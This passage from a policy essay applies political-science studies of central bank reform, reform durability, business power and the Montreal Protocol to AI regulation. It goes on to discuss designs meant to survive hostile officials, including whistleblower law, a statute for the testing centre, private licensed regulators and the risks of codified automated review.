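The next table uses invented values. The lobby wants 50 percent inflation (α = 50, β = 1), and reform raises b from 1 to 4.

| Limits on rulers (λ) | Inflation before reform | Inflation after reform | Fall in points | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49.0% | 46.2% | 2.8 | 6% |
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 15.0 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.9 | 74% |

Central bank reform lowers inflation by the most percentage points where limits on rulers are moderate, but the fall as a share of the starting level keeps growing as limits get stronger. Romer thought the more dependable prediction was that, for a given starting level of inflation, reform has a greater effect where limits are stronger. That prediction is also more useful for AI. Well-governed countries gained little from central bank reform because they had already dealt with inflation, but no country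 has yet dealt with the risks of frontier models. If the same logic holds, AI rules should achieve most where limits on rulers are strongest.

The evidence is fragile. Alberto Alesina, the study's other discussant, found that removing Argentina made the key estimates for the full sample statistically insignificant. Moving a handful of countries from the medium group to the weak one made the pattern disappear. Romer counted only six of the 40 countries where inflation after reform was clearly lower than its earlier course would suggest, although all six were in the medium group. He also disliked the averaging, because it put Spain and Turkey in the medium group even though they had had the top score for a decade before their reforms. Acemoglu and colleagues claim only a correlation, because governments often passed these laws along with other measures against inflation.

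### When one route is blocked

The same study describes a "seesaw effect". If a reform blocks one way of serving a powerful interest but leaves that interest as strong as before, politicians will look for another way. In the medium group, government spending rose by about 1 percent of national income soon after the central bank became independent, and by about 5 percent in the long run. This result was less robust than the inflation result.

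Colombia shows how one way of winning support can replace another. In the 1970s President Misael Pastrana needed support after a disputed election, so he had the central bank give easy credit to favoured companies and industries. In the mid-1990s President Ernesto Samper also needed support, after the discovery that he had received money from a drug cartel. By then the bank was independent, so he raised public employees' wages and military spending instead.

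Several of the seven cases look similar in that when one method failed, officials tried another. When the US Senate refused to override state AI laws, President Trump turned to lawsuits, threats to withhold money and pressure on Utah's legislators. Indonesian police failed to cripple the KPK by prosecuting its leaders, and politicians later did more damage by changing its statute and the employment status of its staff.

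The substitute can also be worse than the original. In one version of the model, reform leaves both the public and the lobby worse off because the lobby still gets favours, but in a more expensive form. Something like this happened when the US government dropped a proposed rule requiring AI developers to file reports, then used export law to force Anthropic's models off the market.

### Why some reforms last

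*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) compares six American reforms that promised broad public benefits and faced organised opponents. Most did not survive intact, according to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008). Congress rarely needed to repeal them, because it could leave the original law in place and add new policies that defeated its purpose, which Patashnik calls smothering.

Airline deregulation lasted. It abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had defended the old system, and drove the airlines that had gained most from regulation into bankruptcy. New airlines entered and invested in routes that suited open competition, so they would have lost money if Congress had restored the old rules. Landy and Levin report that Congress had also bought off some opponents with regional subsidies. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, call the transition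 long and at times unpredictable but find little reason to regret it.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 fared worse. It lowered tax rates and paid for this by closing loopholes. Even George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when it passed, pushed for new corporate loopholes after he was elected president in 1988, as Patashnik and Zelizer point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. The companies that wanted tax breaks were still in business, and Congress could still grant those breaks. The damage was partial, since even Mehrotra and Bayer, who describe the Act as unravelling, do not think later governments completely overturned it.

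Patashnik argues that lasting reforms break up the group of agencies, companies and politicians that ran the old policy, and give new groups a reason to defend the new one. Most AI proposals would do little of this. A testing law would leave the largest developers as rich and well organised as before, and it would need an agency to keep operating, whereas airline reform succeeded partly by closing one. The law might create a few defenders, including companies that sell audits, but they would want more testing whether or not it made anyone safer.

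Changing officials' incentives may be harder still. Kelman helped lead another of the six reforms, which gave federal purchasing officers more freedom to seek good value. Many staff and suppliers welcomed it. But members of Congress still gained more from exposing a scandal than from praising a sensible risk, and the officers never fully adopted the bolder habits the reformers wanted. An AI regulator's staff would face a legislature with similar incentives.

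### When the public is not watching

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, tries to explain when companies win and lose. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The public seldom paid attention to the subject, parties and legislatures mostly left it alone, and organised managers made the rules. In the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

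Four decisions about AI give a rough test. The table sorts them by how much public attention each received and by whether a single official could block the outcome the industry disliked.

| | One official could block it | Many people had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Less attention | Governor Hochul's cuts to the RAISE Act: developers gained | The EU's transfer of machinery to a separate law: manufacturers gained |
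| More attention | Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047: developers gained | The US Senate's vote on the ten-year moratorium: the industry lost |

Three of these cases fit Culpepper's finding, but the veto of SB 1047 does not. That bill had prominent supporters and opponents, and the opponents still got what they wanted. Attention may hurt companies mainly when many politicians must agree, since the companies' opponents then have many people they can try to win over. Or perhaps only people who already followed AI paid attention to the argument over SB 1047, and most Californians never heard of it. Polls from the time that asked how much voters cared about each decision would help separate these explanations.

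Culpepper thinks managers get their influence more from skilled lobbying and legislators' deference than from campaign donations. The 2026 elections support him on donations, since the industry's super PACs lost most of the competitive races they entered. Companies had, however, obtained useful changes to bills through ordinary lobbying. Large donations can even harm the donor's cause by drawing attention to it, as Alex Bores said of the campaign against him.

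Culpepper (2021) later argued in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that business has become more divided and that individual large companies now often act for themselves. This lets governments play them off against one another, as Britain's did with its largest banks after the financial crisis. Governments could do the same with AI developers, because the developers already disagree about regulation and compete for government favour.

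The same article discusses Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan's research on Ireland. Irish governments of every party have had to consider what Silicon Valley companies want, and the companies rely on Ireland for low taxes and support in EU negotiations. When each side depends so heavily on the other, a company may not need to ask for lenient enforcement. This could be one reason the slow Irish data protection cases have produced so little direct evidence of capture.

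### Cases chosen because something went wrong

All seven cases are in this comparison because somebody weakened, blocked or misused an institution, so they can show how that happens but not how often. They also cannot show that a shared feature causes failure, because successful institutions may have it too. The FAA, for example, delegated heavily during the years when American airlines had almost no fatal accidents.

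Studies that cover every programme of a certain kind, including unremarkable ones, give better evidence on frequency. In the Niskanen Center's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, Patashnik describes one such study of American government programmes, by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing substantially or ending. The chance over the decade was 34 to 40 percent, so most programmes lasted the decade without substantial change. About 15 percent had ended within 20 years.

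These odds are probably too optimistic for an AI regulator. Many government programmes pay people who will fight to keep them, but a regulator imposes costs on companies, which will try to weaken it. Reforms that took on organised interests did worse. Most of the six Patashnik studied were weakened, and Landy and Levin count at least as many failures as successes among attempts to redesign markets. However, neither set of cases is a random sample, and both include reforms that worked.

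### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, like the 1946 plan, asked rival countries to give up a useful technology, and it succeeded. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that were used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans and that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The first version required rich countries to halve their use by about the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying substances it covers.

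A common explanation is that the largest producer wanted the treaty. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and in 1986 it publicly backed international limits. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. DuPont could hope to sell more expensive substitutes that smaller rivals would struggle to develop. A treaty would also bind its European competitors, while an American law would have bound mainly American producers.

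But DuPont had resisted regulation for most of the previous decade and had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. It changed its position after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, when new American limits were becoming likely anyway. It accepted a complete phase-out only in March 1988, after further scientific evidence and six months after governments had signed the treaty. DuPont's interests also cannot explain why poorer countries joined. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes.

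The producers' interests do more to explain why industry resistance collapsed so quickly than why governments acted. Scientific evidence and the threat of national laws came first and changed what was profitable for DuPont.

AI developers have much more to lose than DuPont did. CFCs were a sideline for DuPont, but frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company has a substitute that does the same work without the danger. Cheating is also easier to detect under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, which they had detected by measuring the air at distant stations. They later traced the emissions largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. No comparable measurement would reliably reveal a forbidden training run.

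## Designs meant to survive hostile officials

The Montreal Protocol succeeded after DuPont changed sides. Opponents of AI laws may never do the same, so some writers assume that a hostile official will one day run the agency, and they try to limit in advance the damage that official could do. Aircraft designers similarly plan for an engine to fail in flight and make sure the aircraft can land without it.

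Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* applies to AI law the engineering idea of graceful degradation, in which a system keeps partly working when some of its components fail. Under both Biden and Trump, federal AI policy has depended on the executive branch for technical expertise, implementation and oversight. A president who dislikes a policy can therefore undo much of it quickly, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. The essay recommends writing powers into statute and dividing them among the courts, Congress and the states, so that some of them still work if the executive branch fails to do its part.

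### A route around the Labor Department

One of the essay's two examples is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. Most existing whistleblower laws protect employees only if they report illegal conduct. Few laws cover AI, so an engineer who sees a model display a dangerous ability during testing may have no clearly protected way to report it. The bill would protect disclosures about security vulnerabilities, AI-related violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed, so they could report it before anyone was hurt.

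An employee whose company retaliated would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal district court. A hostile labor secretary could therefore delay a case for six months, but not indefinitely. Asterisk concedes that the department could rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline, though others could then criticise its official position.

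The bill therefore protects better against neglect than against active hostility. An official who ignores a complaint for more than 180 days loses control of it, but one who rejects it before then may not. Congress could close this gap by letting employees go to court whatever the department decides.

Whistleblowers also need somebody to act on what they disclose. Legal protection might have helped the Boeing designees who feared the consequences if they reported pressure, but it would have done less for the FAA experts who objected to the 737 MAX's rudder cable, because their managers heard their objections and overruled them.

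### The advisers Congress stopped paying

A member of Congress who receives an engineer's warning may be unable to judge it. According to an essay in Asterisk, Congress often gets its knowledge of AI from industry lobbyists, the executive branch and a small group of experts whose independence varies. Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment once gave members nonpartisan analysis of scientific and technical questions. The essay proposes reviving the office or creating something similar, which could advise on what models can do, new safety risks and where to set computing thresholds. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, have introduced a bill to revive the office.

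Such an office would have been useful in June 2026, when House members asked the commerce secretary for the technical evidence against Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic could have shown the office Amazon's report on the jailbreak, and members could then have formed a view without waiting for the Commerce Department.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and no president could close it. But Congress itself cut off the office's funding in 1995, after Republicans won both houses. The new majority may have distrusted the office's advice or mainly wanted to save money. Later members had to deal with the internet and then AI without it. The office's main beneficiaries were legislators who would need advice in the future, and they could not defend its budget, just as Chad's future generations could not defend their savings fund.

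A revived office would need defenders who rely on it, such as committee chairs from both parties who use its work every month. Multi-year funding would make it harder to close in a single budget, though Congress could repeal that funding too.

The essay also suggests a more ambitious scheme for the states, whose attorneys general enforce much of the law on AI but mostly lack technical staff. Congress would fund a network of experts that state officials and courts could use on neutral terms. It would be based at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. According to the essay, this would probably require a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber, but in January 2027 Democrats will control Congress and not the presidency. The FTC is also an odd home for a plan meant to withstand a hostile president, because presidents nominate its commissioners.

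### A statute for the testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre is an obvious candidate for protection by statute, since a commerce secretary can currently cut back its work without asking Congress. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

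The bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the centre's current duties a legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". A secure legal position might also help it recruit.

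The events of 2026 suggest what a statute would need to contain. A statute that only established the centre would have made it harder to abolish, but nobody tried to do that. Officials told the centre to stop publishing, so the law would have to require publication by a deadline, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. The White House had the centre's director removed within days, so the law would have to give the director a fixed term and list the grounds for dismissal. The government also withdrew Fable under export law, which a statute about the centre would not have changed. To address that, Congress would have to require officials to obtain the centre's assessment before they restrict a model, or within a few days afterwards in an emergency.

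A statute with all of these clauses could still fail. Indonesia's parliament gave the KPK strong powers in law and later took less than two weeks to rewrite them. But a hostile American president would need majorities in both houses to do the same, and the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws suggests that such majorities can be hard to get. The statute mainly helps by raising the number of people who have to agree before the centre loses its powers.

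Sponsors may also have to offer something in return for those votes. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for the centre and let it license private organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that the draft combined a legal basis for existing federal programmes with a three-year override of state AI laws. Transformer reports that the override was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

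That would have been a bad trade for anyone worried about hostile officials. State laws are among the few AI rules that a president cannot suspend, and the draft would have replaced them with an agency run by the president's appointees.

Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security work. A move might give the centre more sympathetic colleagues, but the head of its new department would still answer to the president.

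### Private regulators with public licences

Other writers would put much of the work outside government altogether. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark want governments to decide what result they require and leave the method to private regulators. They describe how this could work for the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
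2. A public expert group licenses companies whose tests can justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins.
3. Developers choose among the licensed companies and pay them.
4. The expert group keeps checking the companies' work and can suspend or revoke a licence.

The testing companies would compete on cost and efficiency, but one that saved money by testing badly would risk its licence. The scheme mainly addresses the government's shortage of expertise, since officials might supervise five or ten testing companies instead of 1,000 regulated companies. Rival testing companies would also have a reason to expose one another's cheating. The scheme also offers some protection against a hostile government, because a testing company with licences in several countries could survive the loss of one.

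Hadfield and Clark accept, however, that a market with only two or three developers could hardly support several competing regulators. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so competition among regulators may be weakest for the most dangerous systems. Hadfield and Clark also admit that their scheme "cannot fix a lack of political will". They cite as a warning the credit rating agencies that judged the safety of investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The law shielded those agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally supervised them.

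Ball fears that a central regulator would attract every industry that AI threatens, and so proposes a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A developer that passed would gain protection from tort lawsuits (civil claims for injury or loss) when somebody else misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

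Ball also has an answer to the worry that developers will all choose the most lenient body. If that body ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it has certified loses legal protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator, even one that had treated it well.

Officials might hesitate to revoke a private body's licence for the same reason that the World Bank settled with Chad, which is that the punishment would also damage things they wanted to protect. If one body had certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits on the same day, including any that had done nothing wrong. Developers would also have little reason to join the scheme if courts rarely held them responsible for their customers' conduct.

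### The self-regulation order that stalled

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA's members fund it, and its authority comes from a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the AI proposal, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The article's anonymous sources said technology and Wall Street firms would have a larger role in setting safety standards.

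Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that month. Independent technical experts would review models, the industry would fund their salaries and computing power, and the federal government would oversee them. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. They had good reason to want predictable rules after the government's improvised restrictions in June, so their support does not show that they expected to control the regulator.

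Bessent's proposal left the regulator's funding, its tests and the SEC's role unsettled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such choices would decide whether the regulator worked. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (28 August 2026).

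Even if the order had been signed, the next president could have revoked it, just like Biden's. Private ownership does not protect a regulator whose authority comes only from an executive order.

### Who would capture the private regulator?

Several groups could gain control of a private regulator, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others.

| Who might capture it | Source of their power | Possible safeguard |
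|---|---|---|
| Developers, as customers | They can take their fees elsewhere | A public body assigns regulators and pools the fees |
| Developers, as board members | They can choose its managers and set its budget | A majority of public members, fixed in statute |
| Former industry staff | They may own shares in developers or hope to return | Compulsory sale of shares, and a limit on such staff |
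| Government officials | They can revoke its licence | Published grounds for revocation and an appeal to a court |

In so small a market, developers would have considerable power over the private regulators they pay. Suppose five developers each pay $10 million a year for testing, and two regulators share the work. The regulator with three customers earns $30 million and would lose a third of it if one dissatisfied developer left. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) identifies this problem in today's arrangements, in which companies test their own models or choose the vendors who do. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and provide funding. Evaluators with such funding would have less to fear from a dissatisfied developer, though developers might then try to influence the clearinghouse.

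FINRA shows how a board's composition can itself become a target. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board. This would reverse the public-majority requirement imposed after a 1996 enforcement case against FINRA's predecessor. The report comes from a little-known news site. If it is accurate, the public majority has lasted about 30 years, and its survival now depends on the SEC.

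Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The private schemes for AI are largely consistent with this, since all of them keep a government supervisor. A hostile official would have the most power in that supervisory role. Ball would put senior science officials on his licensing commission, and presidents choose many of those officials. The officials could threaten the licence of a private body that had certified a company the president disliked. Ball tries to prevent this by limiting the commission to technical questions and denying it broad rulemaking power, but a court would have to enforce those limits.

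### How fixed rules can help a hostile successor

Limits of that kind are a form of codification, which replaces officials' discretion with written rules, tests and records. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that codification can eventually help the officials it was meant to restrain. His model covers government offices that use AI to make administrative decisions, not agencies that regulate AI companies.

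An office that uses AI in this way needs fixed criteria and good records so that courts and auditors can check its decisions. These safeguards make blatant abuse easier to catch. But suppose a new president wants to quietly turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. In an office run by people, the president's allies would have to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If a language model reviews the decisions against fixed criteria, the allies can submit one draft after another until one passes.

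The allies gain a large advantage from being able to try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of passing review and doing lasting harm, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63 percent. Stable rules make this worse because the allies can use what they learn from one refusal in the next attempt. If the chance per attempt rises to 2 percent, the chance of at least one success rises to 87 percent.

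With simplified symbols, Peterson's main equations are

p = 1 − exp(−(m + h·x·s))

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)(1 − p).

- s is the degree of codification, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- x is the scale of the system, which can stand for the share of official business that passes through it.
- h measures how much scale and codification together help a hostile successor.
- m is the vulnerability to quiet abuse that would exist without the system.
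- p is the probability that quiet abuse succeeds, through actions that pass review but weaken the limits on power.
- F₀ is the probability that open, plainly illegal abuse succeeds.
- F is the probability that at least one kind of abuse succeeds, assuming that an autocrat has already taken office.

The expression exp(−a) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −a. The table sets m = 0.05, h = 2 and x = 0.5, except in the last column, where stronger safeguards reduce h to 0.5. These values are invented for illustration, and the model is untested.

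| Codification (s) | Open abuse (F₀) | Quiet abuse (p) | Total risk (F) | Total risk if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

The first rules help a lot, because they cut the chance of open abuse from 70 to 30 percent. The next set cuts it by only 10 more points and makes quiet abuse much easier, so the total risk rises again. In general, more codification becomes harmful once (1 − F₀)·h·x is larger than the rate at which F₀ falls as s increases. Here h·x equals 1, so the comparison is between 1 − F₀ and that rate. In the first step, F₀ falls at an average rate of 1, which is higher than 1 − F₀ (0.3 to 0.7). In the second step, the rate is only 0.25, which is lower than 1 − F₀ (0.7 to 0.8).

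Codification continues to reduce the risk when the stronger safeguards are in place. Peterson suggests limiting how many drafts political leaders can put through review, separating the people who test a decision from those who carry it out, and giving victims a quick way to challenge it. He warns that governments can expand an automated system faster than they can build these protections. A later democratic government may repair only part of the system, because public services have come to depend on it.

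The rise in risk is not inevitable, even without strong safeguards. It depends on early rules preventing most blatant abuse and later ones adding little, which is plausible but which nobody has measured here. Clearer rules can also remove ambiguities that a hostile successor would exploit, and Peterson accepts that this could cancel the effect. His argument can be tested by checking whether, after a hostile government takes over, more of its disputed decisions survive procedural challenges in offices with highly standardised automated review than in similar offices without it.

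### Fixing duties without fixing the test

The Asterisk essay argues for more codification and Peterson warns against too much, but they mostly mean different things by it. The essay is about establishing agencies and their duties by statute, while Peterson is concerned about the detailed criteria an office uses to approve a decision. A statute could guarantee the testing centre's existence and budget and require it to publish each result within 30 days, without specifying the questions it asks a model.

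Peterson distinguishes records that help outsiders check a decision from standard criteria that help insiders predict it. In his model, better records always reduce the risk and more standard criteria always increase it. This suggests that an AI regulator should publish its results and reasons but change its tests regularly, which would also make it harder for developers to prepare models for them. But a hostile director could use unpublished tests to fail a critic's model unfairly, so a court or an adviser to Congress would have to be able to inspect the tests afterwards.

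How much codification is too much depends on where an institution starts. The American testing centre has no statute, and the government restricted Fable without published criteria. This situation is close to the top row of the table, where fixed rules help most. Indonesia's civics test is closer to Peterson's fear, because the KPK's leaders used an official personnel procedure to remove experienced investigators. For American AI policy, neglect and excessive discretion are now the more urgent dangers.

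Dividing power can also slow a later government that has a good policy and needs to act quickly, as the Asterisk essay acknowledges. Suppose three independent bodies must all approve a rule, and each has an 80 percent chance of approving a good one and a 30 percent chance of approving a bad one. Only about 3 percent of bad rules would pass, but about half of the good ones (49 percent) would be blocked. The essay still favors divided power while the risks of AI are so uncertain, because it prevents any single official from deciding which harms matter.

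That preference is easier to defend for permanent rules than for emergencies. If a newly released model really could break into hospital networks, waiting for three approvals might be disastrous. A law could let one official halt a release for 14 days and require a judge to approve any extension. Under such a law, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable four days before it actually lifted the controls. A hostile official could still use the 14-day halt to hurt a company during a product launch, so the law would also have to forbid a second halt on the same evidence.
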